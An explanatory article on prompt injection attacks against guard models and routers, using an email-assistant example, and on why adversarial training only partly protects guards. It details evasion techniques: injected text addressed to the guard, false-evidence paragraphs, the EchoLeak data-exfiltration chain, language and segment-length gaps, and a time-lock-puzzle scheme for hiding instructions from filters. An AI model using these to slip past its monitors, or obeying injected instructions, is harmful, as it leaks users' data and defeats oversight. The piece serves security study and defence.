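# Prompt injection against guard models and routers, and whether adversarial training protects them

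## What are prompt injection, guard models and routers?

Prompt injection is text placed where a language model will read it, which makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or user's. It can do more harm when the application can send mail, open web pages, run code or spend money. Many developers respond by adding a second model. A guard model labels text or actions as safe or unsafe so that the system can block the unsafe ones. A router reads a request and decides which model, tool or agent will handle it. Both read text that an attacker may have written, so an attacker can target them too.

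Developers often harden such a component with adversarial training, in which they train it on inputs written to fool it, each with the correct label. This plausibly helps against the attacks in the training data, but it is much less obvious that it helps against attacks nobody has written yet.

For example, a company's email assistant might summarise an employee's mail, find an invoice, or write and send a reply. A guard checks each incoming message for prompt injection before the assistant's main model reads it. A router sends the employee's easy requests to a cheap model and the hard ones to an expensive model. A stranger then sends a friendly message that, near the bottom, asks the assistant to find the latest sales figures and forward them to an outside address.

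### Instructions and data in one sequence

Text enters a language model as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. The developer's instructions, the employee's request and the stranger's email are all part of that one sequence. Current models enforce no security boundary between these parts, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

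He compares prompt injection with a nearly thirty-year-old attack on databases. Programs query databases in a language called SQL. A careless program pastes whatever a visitor types into a web form into a query, so a visitor who types SQL can get the database to run it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command and the visitor's text separately, and the database engine never interprets the text as a command, whatever it contains. This works because executing a command and storing a value are different operations in a database, whereas a language model has only one operation, predicting what comes next.

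In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022), the programmer who named prompt injection, at first hoped for the same solution, a way to pass the model its instructions in one parameter and the data in another. One OpenAI model at the time already accepted separate "instruction" and "input" parameters, but injections in the input still worked on it. By April 2023, Willison had added a note that the idea looked extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, on the current architecture.

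Developers now mark each piece of text with tags that show whether it comes from the developer, the user or a tool, and they train models to rank the pieces accordingly. But the tags are themselves tokens in the sequence, and a model has to learn how much weight to give them. To measure how well this works, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to detect which tag a passage was under. They then applied the probes to passages whose style didn't match their tag. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, text in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with about 85% probability, even when all of it was under the user's tag. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate was 2% among attempts where the probes measured the least confusion and 70% among those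 where they measured the most.

David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has. His argument rests on how current models work, so a different design could overturn it. He treats detection, training and tagging as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none, and a guard model is another such attempt.

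### Who attacks and who is harmed

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which a developer's prompt told GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to translate a sentence, but GPT-3 followed an instruction inside the sentence instead. Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" the next day, by analogy with SQL injection. Within the week a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that replied to any post about remote work, and strangers soon got it to threaten to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work.

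In those cases the attacker typed straight into the application, which is called direct prompt injection. It mostly harms the developer, whose product does something embarrassing or reveals its instructions. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, described attacks by someone other than the user, which they called indirect prompt injection. The attacker plants text in content that the model will fetch, such as a web page, an email or a tool's output, and the victim is a user who asked an innocent question. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's system, and can wait for a search engine to bring up the page or send the text by email. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack on Bing's chat assistant, among other targets. Text on a web page could steer the assistant in the browser's sidebar even when the visitor could not see the text. The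 harms they listed include stolen data, fraud, false summaries, and a worm that spreads when an email assistant reads one poisoned message and sends out others.

David C gives a more everyday example. A recruiter's software uses a model to score CVs, and one candidate hides an instruction in their CV for the model to approve it. The victims are the recruiter and the other candidates.

A jailbreak is an input by which the user gets a model to produce what its developer forbids. The user is the attacker, as in a direct injection, but the attack breaks the developer's rules about content, and any harm is to the developer's reputation or to people affected by what the user does with the answer. Under the test in Willison's collected posts, *Prompt injection* (2025), an attack is not prompt injection if the application never joins trusted text to untrusted text. But usage varies. Pillar Security's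 *the terminology problem causing security teams real risks* names two standard catalogues of attacks, OWASP's list for language-model applications and MITRE ATLAS, that classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection.

The difference matters to anyone who buys or trains a guard. Willison warns that a detector trained on jailbreaks may stop a request for a weapon recipe disguised as a bedtime story but let through an email that asks for the latest sales figures (his example). An employee could send the assistant the same sentence and be entitled to an answer, so the email is an attack only because of where it came from.

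### Injections on the open web

For some years most of the evidence came from researchers' demonstrations. Google then searched Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion public web pages, for injections that other people had planted. It published the results in a post that Search Engine World's *Google Says Prompt Injection Moving From Theory Into Real Abuse* dates to 23 April 2026. Google first searched for well-known injection phrases, but most of the hits were harmless research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. It then used its Gemini model to classify each suspicious passage by its purpose and whether it fitted the surrounding page, and human reviewers checked the results.

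Much of what remained was tame. Some site owners had hidden instructions that change an assistant's tone as a prank, and others gave AI summarisers helpful guidance or told them to recommend the owner's business over its rivals. Some tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of passages were written to steal data, and others to delete the files on the reader's machine. Google judged these crude and mostly the work of individuals running experiments or playing pranks, and saw little sign of the more advanced techniques researchers published in 2025. It repeated the scan on several snapshots and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025.

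The survey reports that rise without absolute counts, so it may have started from a small base. The search will also have missed injections with unusual wording, and Common Crawl skips most social media and everything behind a login. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that researchers at Forcepoint, a security company, published real-world cases in the same week. So people outside laboratories do plant injections, and probably plant more than before. The survey doesn't measure how often assistants obey injections, and it would miss a message like the stranger's, which goes to a single inbox.

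### Where guards and routers sit

The model or agent whose inputs or outputs a guard checks is the protected model. The guard is usually much smaller, because it has to run on every message without adding much delay or expense. In the email assistant it could sit in any of four places:

- On the input, where it reads what the employee types. This is the natural place to look for jailbreaks.
- On tool results, where it reads each email or web page before the protected model does. The guard in the example sits here.
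- On the output, where it reads the assistant's answer before the employee does and can catch a malicious link or leaked data.
- On proposed actions, where it compares what the assistant is about to do with what the employee asked for. Forwarding sales figures to a stranger looks odd after a request for a summary.

A guard's position determines how much of the attacker's wording reaches it. A guard on tool results receives all of it, which allows guard-targeted injection, meaning text addressed to the guard to change its verdict. Willison's first post, which gave prompt injection its name, already includes an example by Marco Buono in which the injected text also instructs the detector to report that no injection took place, and the detector does so. A guard on proposed actions receives less of the attacker's text, although some may still reach it through the contents of the action, such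 as the body of a draft email.

Routers can sort requests by cost, safety, or the task or tool involved. The email assistant's router sorts by cost and is meant to use the expensive model only when a request needs it. A mistake wastes money or produces a worse answer. A safety router works with a guard. When the guard flags a request, the router sends it to a less capable model instead of the main one, which is called a safety fallback. A mistake here can send a dangerous request to the most capable model. A task or tool router picks the component that fits the job, such as the calendar, the mail search or an agent that can pay invoices. Its mistakes can send a stranger's text to an agent with permission to spend money.

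### Counting a guard's mistakes

Guards typically produce a score, for instance a number between 0 and 1, where a higher number means that the text looks more like an attack. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system blocks whatever scores above it. Suppose that in one month the company receives 10,100 emails, of which 100 contain an injection, and that the guard sorts them like this (the numbers are invented):

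| | Emails with an injection | Harmless emails |
|---|---|---|
| Guard flags | 90 | 100 |
| Guard passes | 10 | 9,900 |
| Total | 100 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of real attacks that the guard flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. Even at that rate, more than half of the 190 emails the guard flagged were harmless, because harmless emails outnumber attacks a hundred to one. One of these false positives might be a security newsletter that quotes an injection to explain it.

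Raising the threshold lets through more of those newsletters but also more attacks, and lowering it blocks more of both. A guard that flags everything has a recall of 100%, so a recall figure means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

The attack success rate is the share of attacks, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches their goal. If 10 of 100 injections get past the guard and the protected model carries out four of them, the attack success rate against the whole system is 4%. For an attacker who only wants a wrong verdict from the guard, the rate is 10%, which is 100% minus the guard's recall. Two studies can therefore correctly report very different rates for the same guard.

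These are rates per attempt, and attackers can try again. If each email had an independent 4% chance of success, at least one of fifty would succeed with probability 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87%. This is roughly why Willison calls 99% a failing grade in application security, because a motivated attacker will look for the remaining 1%. Real attempts are not independent, though. A guard that catches one message will probably catch a near copy of it. Failed attempts also leave traces, and David C advises operators to log enough to notice them, since an attacker will likely have to refine the attack. But an attacker who can see why an attempt failed has a better chance on the next one than this calculation implies.

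### What the attacker can see

A static attack set is a fixed list of attacks, written without knowledge of the defence under test. It is easy to run and lets researchers compare guards. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises in response to how the defence behaves. A guard may do very well on a static set because its training data contained similar attacks, and that result would be weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who changes the message after each failure.

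How well an attacker can adapt depends partly on which of three levels of access they have. An attacker with full access to the guard's weights, the numbers set during training, can calculate how each token affects the score and edit the text accordingly. An attacker who sees only scores can change a sentence, see the score drop from 0.93 to 0.88, and keep the change. An attacker who sees only verdicts learns whether a message was blocked, and needs more attempts to learn as much.

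The stranger who writes to the email assistant is at the bottom of this scale, and may learn only whether the sales figures arrive. But anyone can download several popular guards, so an attacker who guesses which one the company runs can practise on a private copy, with full access, before sending any email.

More access to a system does not always make an attack stronger. Willison summarises *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and twelve others, which reports attacks on twelve published defences using three kinds of automated method. The first was gradient-based, which normally requires access to the model's weights. The second used reinforcement learning, with an attacking model trying attacks on the defended system and observing its outputs over 32 sessions of five rounds each. In the third, a language model wrote candidate attacks, then scored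 and modified them. The gradient-based attacks were the least effective, so keeping a guard's weights secret may protect it less than it seems to.

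## Why can a guard model be fooled?

Guards come in two main designs. An encoder classifier reads a piece of text and outputs only a score. A generative guard is a language model that reads the text, usually alongside a policy, and writes its verdict in words.

### How an encoder classifier reaches a score

Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is a pair of encoder classifiers with 86 million and 22 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. According to the model card, *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, both started as versions of DeBERTa, an open Microsoft model that represents a passage as numbers instead of continuing it. Meta then trained them on labelled text. The harmless examples came from the web and ordinary requests to language models. The malicious ones came from public collections of injections and jailbreaks, injections Meta generated, and Meta's own attempts to break earlier versions.

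When the stranger's message reaches the email assistant, a guard like this handles it in four steps:

1. Software cuts the email into tokens. The guard can take in 512 at a time, which is under 400 English words, so a longer email has to go through in segments.
2. The encoder passes each segment through a stack of layers. Every layer adjusts the representation of each token in light of the others, so "forward" comes out differently beside "email" than beside "goalkeeper".
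3. A final layer converts the result into a probability that the segment is malicious, which is the score.
4. The system blocks the email if any segment scores above the threshold.

Meta's documentation, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, describes a guard that takes one string as input and returns one label, "benign" or "malicious". The guard gets no policy and no description of the assistant's job, so its training determines what counts as malicious. Meta defined this narrowly, as text that explicitly tries to override instructions from the developer or user. The first Prompt Guard had a separate "injection" label for out-of-place commands in third-party material, but Meta dropped it because the category proved too broad to be useful.

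The guard does well within that definition. On a private benchmark of jailbreaks from outside the training data, the larger model caught 97.5% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 21.2% for the first version. Meta credits a new training objective that discourages the guard from overfitting to the harmless examples. The smaller model caught 88.7% in about a fifth of the time.

Meta concedes in the same card that adversaries may develop attacks specifically to evade the guard. It also warns that some attacks depend heavily on the application, and advises developers to train the guard further on their own data. In the card for the first version, *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024), Meta wrote more bluntly that the guard was "not immune to adaptive attacks" and that attackers could use its public release to construct them. Meta still thought the guard worth running, since less motivated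 attackers use familiar phrases and every attack has to get past both the guard and the protected model. That reasoning seems right for casual attackers, but it is less reassuring about someone who practises on a downloaded copy of the guard.

### How a generative guard reaches a verdict

Llama Guard 4 is a 12-billion-parameter model that Meta made by stripping down Llama 4 Scout, a general-purpose language model, and training what remained to classify content. According to Meta's *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, it reads a prompt or a response and writes "safe" or "unsafe", followed by the codes of any categories violated. There are fourteen categories, including violent crime, hate and false information about elections. Prompt injection isn't among them, and the closest category is abuse of a code interpreter. Llama Guard 4 could therefore label an injected request to forward sales figures "safe" and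 be correct under its own rules.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, which have 20 and 120 billion parameters, interpret a policy that the developer supplies at each run instead of using a fixed list (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). Mozilla.ai's page *gpt-oss-safeguard* documents one way to run them, in which the software puts the policy into the system message and the guard writes out its reasoning, then ends its reply with a one-word verdict. The company with the email assistant could add a rule about outside requests for internal data and have it in force within hours, with no training.

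Despite this flexibility, OpenAI notes in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can outperform the guard. The guard is also slow and expensive to run. For this reason, OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose which content a similar internal model examines.

Some guards combine the two designs. Ant Group's SingGuard Team (2026) released four guards of between 0.8 and 9 billion parameters in *SingGuard-NSFA*. In one mode, the guard writes an analysis and then names the risks it found. In the other, small classifiers read the guard's internal representation of the last token and output a probability for each type of risk in about 50 milliseconds. The team intends the fast mode for live traffic and the slow one for audits and human review.

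### Features that only accompany attacks

A guard model can reduce its error on labelled training examples by using any feature that separates malicious text from benign text. If most malicious examples tell a model to disregard its instructions, the vocabulary of those requests is a simple and accurate signal, even though it isn't what makes the text an attack.

Suppose a stranger's email, written like a courteous letter from a supplier, asks the software reading the mailbox to do an extra task. A person who read to the end would notice that something was wrong. But a guard model may give the email a low risk score if most of the courteous letters in its training data were labelled harmless. The same reliance on tone and wording can make a guard flag harmless text that contains words common in attacks.

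Results from different test sets fit this explanation. Meta found that the first Prompt Guard caught 99.5% of injections drawn from the same datasets as its training examples, but only 71.4% of a set of difficult indirect injections from elsewhere, with false positive rates of about 1% in both cases. Mozilla.ai's page *Prompt Guard 2* reports results for that model on several public test sets. Its recall, the share of attacks it caught, was 97% on the Gandalf attack set, but its F1 score was only 0.24 on a set from the company deepset. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines recall with precision, the share of flagged texts that really are attacks. If the guard raised no false alarms on the deepset texts, a score of 0.24 would mean a recall of about 13%.

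Some of that gap may come from different definitions of injection. Prompt Guard 2 is designed to detect explicit attempts to override instructions, so it will score worse on a dataset that also labels milder prompts as injections. Still, Meta explains the guard's good results by saying that prompts similar to known injection payloads reliably get the highest scores. This helps against attackers who copy known payloads, but it gives other attackers a reason to write something dissimilar.

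The SingGuard Team tried to remove the shortcut from the training data. It used 74 open language models to write pairs of examples, one risky and one harmless, in which the harmless text deliberately shared the risky text's surface features. A guard can't tell such a pair apart by vocabulary alone. All four guards scored an F1 of at least 94% on the team's own benchmarks, and the largest scored 91% on a set adapted from five public sources, a fairly small drop. These results don't show how much the pairs contributed, since the guards also had far more varied training data than most.

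### Text that addresses the guard

A generative guard has the same weakness as the model it protects. Its policy and the stranger's text are in one sequence, so it can follow an instruction in the text it is supposed to judge. Guard-targeted injection exploits this. In the email assistant, the stranger might add a paragraph, supposedly from the company's security team, with an instruction to label the email safe. If the guard complies, the main model receives the whole message, including the request for the sales figures.

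The added text could supply false evidence instead of an order, for example that the employee's manager approved the request yesterday. A guard that reasons before it answers may copy this claim into its analysis and then reason sensibly from it to the wrong verdict. Longer reasoning gives the guard more chances to notice that the claim is false, but also more chances to draw wrong conclusions from it.

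Meta acknowledges that Llama Guard 4, being a language model, may be open to prompt injection, and refers developers to Prompt Guard 2, an encoder model, to detect such attacks. If a developer uses Prompt Guard 2 to screen text for Llama Guard 4, an attacker needs a message that gets past Prompt Guard 2, changes Llama Guard 4's verdict and still works on the protected model. Such a message is harder to write, although a single email can contain separate passages aimed at each model.

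One might expect a model trained to be a guard to be less easily led than the general-purpose model it came from. OpenAI published figures that suggest otherwise. In one test, the system message forbade the model to output a certain phrase unless a secret condition was met, and a user message tried to get the phrase out of it anyway. The score is higher when the model resists more often:

| Model | General-purpose version | Guard version |
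|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, 120 billion parameters | 0.780 | 0.728 |
| gpt-oss, 20 billion parameters | 0.639 | 0.512 |

OpenAI had trained the guards to prioritize the system message over conflicting user messages, but their scores still fell. OpenAI says more research is needed to understand why. The larger guard did improve on a related test of whether a user could extract the system message. OpenAI ran these tests with the guards acting as chatbots, a use it doesn't recommend, so the table doesn't measure injection attacks on guards. Still, the results make it hard to assume that training a model to classify text also teaches it to ignore instructions in the text.

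The SingGuard Team addresses the problem more directly. Its software wraps everything untrusted in boundary tags, and the training examples show the guard analysing the text between the tags instead of acting on it. The team also told the models that labelled those examples to treat any commands inside untrusted content as data. This approach probably helps, but it relies on the guard having learned to treat tagged text differently, even though the tags are themselves just tokens. Ye and colleagues found that the style of a passage can outweigh the tag it sits under, which gives reason to doubt that the guard will always do so.

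An encoder outputs only a score, so an injected instruction can't make it write "safe". But the score depends on every token in the segment, so an attacker can look for additions or odd spellings that lower it. Meta changed how Prompt Guard 2 divides text into tokens for this reason, which should make inserted spaces and broken-up words less effective. SingGuard's fast mode also outputs only probabilities, but it uses a language model to compute them from the text, so an injected instruction could in principle affect them.

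### Attacks that read as ordinary business

Suppose the stranger's email is one friendly line asking for the latest sales figures before Friday. It doesn't give an AI system a command or try to override anything. As in Willison's example, only its origin makes it an attack, so better training on the wording won't help. The right label depends on who sent the message, what that person is entitled to see, and what the employee asked the assistant to do.

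Meta pointed out in its 2024 model card that the same input can be harmless or malicious depending on how an application uses it, and that attacks can be too application-specific for a single model to capture. The narrow definition in Prompt Guard 2 is one response to this problem. It makes the guard more precise but leaves some attacks out of scope.

Benchmarks can miss this problem. When the SingGuard Team adapted the five public datasets, it kept only samples whose risk could be identified from a single message. If an injection had been planted in a tool's output, the team extracted it and presented it alone. Seven language models then voted on each label, and the team discarded samples without a clear majority. These choices are reasonable for a guard meant to judge one text at a time, which is the scope the team states, but they remove cases that require more context. A high score on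 the benchmark therefore doesn't show how a guard would handle the friendly line.

A written policy helps a little. The company could instruct gpt-oss-safeguard to flag any outside request for internal documents. The guard would then catch the stranger, but it would also flag the customers who ask for copies of invoices every day.

A 2025 case shows that an injection in ordinary wording can get past a guard model and expose confidential data. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can search an employee's email and files, and Microsoft used a classifier to detect injections in outside content before it reached Copilot. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Security, a security company, got an email past that classifier by phrasing it as a normal business request to the human recipient. When the employee later asked Copilot about something related, Copilot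 retrieved the email along with internal documents and followed the email's hidden instructions. It put confidential data inside a web address in its answer, and the employee's software loaded that address automatically, which sent the data out without the employee clicking on anything.

Aim built a working demonstration in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft deployed a fix on its servers in May, and the vulnerability became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection weaponised to take data from a production system, which is fair if "weaponised" includes a demonstration by researchers.

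The attack got past the classifier, a filter on links in Copilot's answers, and a rule about which sites those answers could load images from. It is hard to tell from outside why the classifier missed the email. The message lacked the usual vocabulary of attacks, which suggests the classifier had learned to rely on surface features such as wording. But the message also resembled requests that employees routinely receive, so a classifier strict enough to block it might also have blocked many legitimate emails.

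### Meanings that a small guard misses

A guard is usually much smaller than the model it protects, so it may fail to understand something that the protected model understands. If the company picks the 22-million-parameter Prompt Guard 2 for its speed and the stranger writes in Thai, the guard may understand very little of the message, even though the main model reads Thai about as easily as English.

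A guard model can miss attacks in languages it handles poorly. Meta measures detection with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. On attacks in several languages, it reports an AUC of 0.995 for the larger Prompt Guard 2 model and 0.942 for the smaller, whose base model has no multilingual version. The two are almost level on English attacks. Both models also have a 512-token limit, so longer texts have to be checked in segments. If an instruction only makes sense when the top of a long email is combined with the bottom, a guard that checks segments separately never sees the whole instruction, but the protected model does.

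A developer could close these particular gaps with a better guard. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, ask whether a fast filter that works can always be built, and prove that the answer is no. Their main theorem concerns filters on prompts and rests on four assumptions:

- The filter's builder can send prompts to the protected model and study its answers, but the filter doesn't have full access to the model's weights and architecture when it runs.
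- The filter runs significantly faster than the protected model.
- Harmless prompts are varied, and the filter has to let nearly all of them through. Otherwise it could succeed by blocking everything.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that are quick to create but take a set amount of time to solve, however many computers work on them in parallel.

Under these assumptions, for any source of varied harmless prompts, there is a protected model and a way of writing attack prompts that no filter can distinguish from the harmless ones. Writing the attacks takes about as much computing time as generating the harmless prompts.

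The puzzle in the proof is repeated squaring. Its creator multiplies two secret primes, p and q, to get n, and picks a starting number r. The solver has to start with r and square t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time, to get r^(2^t) mod n. As far as anyone knows, a solver without p and q has to do the squarings one after another. The creator can first replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1), so the calculation takes only moments even with enormous primes and a very large t. For example, let p = 7, q = 11, r = 3 and t = 10. The solver squares ten times. The creator reduces the exponent from 2^10 = 1,024 to 4, its remainder after division by 60, and calculates 3^4 = 81. Both get 4 as the remainder after division by 77.

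The attack then works like this:

1. The attacker creates a puzzle and encrypts a harmful instruction, with a key derived from the solution. To anyone without the time to solve the puzzle, the puzzle and the encrypted instruction look like random bits.
2. A language model normally uses random bits to choose among the likely next words. The attacker has a model write a harmless prompt, but supplies the disguised bits in place of random ones. A filter too fast to solve the puzzle can't tell the result from any other harmless prompt.
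3. The protected model works backwards from the words to the bits, spends the time to solve the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and carries it out.

In the email assistant example, the message might be small talk about a conference. No phrase in it would be suspicious, because the instruction is encoded in the choice between equally natural words at each point.

The company's assistant has no built-in routine for decoding small talk. Ball and colleagues prove that there is a model no fast filter can protect, but they accept that the one they construct behaves in a contrived way. They reply that cryptographers have often seen contrived weaknesses turn into real ones, and cite the 2016 theft of over $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had once looked like a theoretical edge case. This is a good reason not to dismiss the result, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how often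 real models recover meanings that real guards can't.

The main theorem doesn't apply to a guard as large as the model it protects, but a guard that size loses most of the savings of using a smaller one. Ball and colleagues also prove theorems for stronger filters, but these require the protected model to cooperate with the attacker, by sharing a secret key or publishing a key that the attacker can use. They are therefore more relevant to a model that someone has deliberately corrupted, or one that works against its operators, than to prompt injection in a stranger's email.

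Checking the output instead of the prompt doesn't avoid the difficulty in general. Another theorem covers filters that read both the prompt and the answer, even if they run for longer than the model. But it applies to a setting where judging whether an answer is harmful is itself a very hard problem. It doesn't rule out an output guard that only has to detect an unfamiliar web address, which is a much easier task.

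The assumptions also leave defenders other options. A guard that could read the protected model's internal activations, as Ye and colleagues' probes do, would have information that Ball and colleagues assume filters lack. Hiding an instruction also requires variety in the harmless prompts. If an application accepts only a handful of fixed requests, an attacker has almost nowhere to hide an instruction, but an email assistant has to accept whatever people write.

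## What is adversarial training, and what can it teach a guard?

A developer who finds that a courteous email got past the guard will probably label it "malicious", add it to the training data and train again. This is the simplest kind of adversarial training. Researchers working on image classifiers developed more demanding kinds long before language models needed guards, and learned how such training can fail.

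### The objective

In ordinary training, the developer looks for parameters that give a low average error on a set of examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied the case in which an attacker can change each example before the model sees it. Their objective is:

min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ max_δ∈S L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

- θ stands for the model's parameters.
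- x is an input, such as an email, and y is its correct label. D is the distribution that these pairs come from, and in practice the training data stands in for it.
- δ is a change to the input, and S is the set of changes that the attacker may make. For text, x + δ just means a rewritten version of x.
- L is the loss, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability.
- max picks the permitted change with the highest loss, E averages over the examples, and min picks the parameters that make this average as low as possible.

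Suppose that x is the stranger's email, y is "malicious", and S allows only three versions of the email. The guard gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.10 of being malicious (the numbers are invented). A common loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, which comes to 0.05, 0.22 and 2.30. The objective uses the largest loss, 2.30, rather than the average, 0.86, because an attacker who knows the guard will send the third version. Raising the probabilities for the first two versions would not reduce the objective.

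If the objective is close to zero, hardly any permitted change can fool the model on inputs from D, including changes that nobody has thought of. This is a much stronger guarantee than good results on a list of attacks. But it covers only the changes in S, and it depends on finding the maximum. Nobody can calculate the maximum exactly for a large neural network, so developers have to search for it.

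Once the search has found a bad version of an example, the developer trains on it as if it were an ordinary example. Danskin's theorem guarantees that this lowers the objective if the loss is smooth and the search has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for neural networks, but the loss on attacked examples still fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

### Where the attacks come from

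There are three main procedures for approximating the maximum, and they differ greatly in cost.

In **fixed-set training**, the developer collects known attacks once and adds them to the training data. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes three openly documented injection detectors, including Prompt Guard, as small classifiers trained on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks. This method takes few resources, but the attacks stay the same as the guard changes, so the guard can learn to detect them by their surface features alone.

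A developer can do adversarial training in rounds by training a guard, attacking it, adding the new attacks to the training data and training again. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, did this with text classifiers of 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, on tasks such as recognising spam. In each round they optimised 200 attacks against the current model and added them to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data.

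A developer can also start with a fixed set of training samples and then train in rounds against new attacks. *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a guard for web-browsing agents on about 177,000 fixed samples, then on a smaller fixed set that included injections aimed at the guard itself. After that, an attacking model rewrote attacks to get past the current guard, using a memory of what had worked and failed, and the successful attacks became training data for the next version.

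**In-loop search** looks for the worst version of each example at every training step, against the model as it is at that moment. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which starts from a random permitted change, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, returns to the nearest permitted change if it has left S, and repeats. They used seven steps per example for small colour photographs and 40 for handwritten digits. Each step takes roughly as much computation as an ordinary training update, so training with a seven-step search takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

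### The lesson from image classifiers

Early adversarial training on images used a one-step search. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) calculated whether making each pixel lighter or darker would raise the loss, then moved every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that raised it. A network that read handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images. They then trained a network of the same kind on both ordinary and attacked images, recalculating the attacks as the network changed, and the error rate on attacked images fell to 17.9%.

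They also trained networks on random changes of the same size instead of calculated ones. Those networks still got 86.2% and 90.4% of the attacked images wrong, so the benefit came from finding changes that hurt the model, and variety alone did almost nothing. If text behaves similarly, padding a guard's training data with random variations on old attacks probably won't protect it much.

The one-step results overstated how well the training protects a model. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) tested a large photo classifier after one-step training. Its error under a one-step attack was 26.6%, compared with 69.6% for the same network without that training. But when the attack took a small random step before calculating its direction, the trained network's error rose to 64.8%.

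Training had made the loss change so abruptly around each image that calculating the direction of attack at the image itself gave a misleading result. This weakened the attack, and the network had gained much less resistance than the first figure suggested. Consistent with this, attacks calculated on the trained network were also less effective against undefended networks. The same could happen with a guard. If attacks succeed less often as training continues, the guard may have improved, or the method that generates the attacks may have stopped working.

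Other kinds of defence had a similar problem. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference that year. Seven relied on disrupting the attacker's calculations, and attackers can get around that disruption.

Training held up better when it used many steps to search for each attack. Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier, trained this way, was right on 89.3% of images under the strongest attack they tried. On the colour photographs, their adversarially trained network got 87.3% of unaltered images and 45.8% of attacked ones right, while ordinary training gave 95.2% accuracy on unaltered images. They called the result on photographs "still far from satisfactory", but networks trained on strong one-step attacks had shown no resistance to multi-step ones. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues concluded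 that only optimising the attacks inside the training loop has given image classifiers meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack that the search covered.

That restriction matters because the protection can fail outside it. Mądry and colleagues trained the digit classifier against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its accuracy dropped sharply when the changes were slightly larger. Tramèr and colleagues rotated each digit by 20 degrees, then attacked the same classifier with changes within the 0.3 limit, and its accuracy fell to 65%. When they also flipped five random pixels, it fell below 50%. Rotation alone caused less than 5% error, so the digits were still easy to read. Training could include rotated digits, but Tramèr and colleagues asked whether anyone could list every kind of change an attacker might use.

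Training on attacks from a fixed source did give some protection, which qualifies what this history implies for guards. Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks partly on attacks calculated against other, unchanging networks. Under attacks transferred from networks not used in training, this reduced the worst error from 40.8% to about 34% in one design and from 34.5% to 27.0% in another. It didn't protect against multi-step attacks by someone with full access to the trained network. They also proved a limit on the error under future attacks, but only for attacks that are not much stronger on average than the ones in training, and a guard's developer can't ensure that.

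The experiments also did not try retraining in rounds. They support attacking the current model and searching hard for attacks, but retraining in rounds attacks the current model only intermittently. How close it comes to in-loop search would need to be tested separately.

Model size mattered too. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against strong attacks, the networks gave every image the same label, although ordinary training had worked. This is a reason to worry about small guards, though even one with 22 million parameters is far larger than those networks.

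### Why text is harder

A program can make a pixel slightly lighter, but to change text it has to replace one token with another. Gradient-based methods for text estimate a direction in the tokens' numerical representation and then have to map the result back to real tokens. Nasr and colleagues call these methods unreliable, partly because a small change in wording can have large and unpredictable effects on a model.

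The search is also slow. GCG uses gradients to propose replacements for single tokens, tests them and keeps the best. Nasr and colleagues note that optimising a 20-token suffix takes 500 steps, with 512 queries to the model at each step. One attack therefore takes 256,000 queries, whereas the photo classifier's training needed seven gradient steps. Running the search once for each of 20,000 training examples would take about five billion queries, and searching inside the training loop would mean repeating it as the model changed. This helps explain why developers of text classifiers retrain in rounds. Howe and colleagues used a smaller version of this search, but only for the examples they added in each round.

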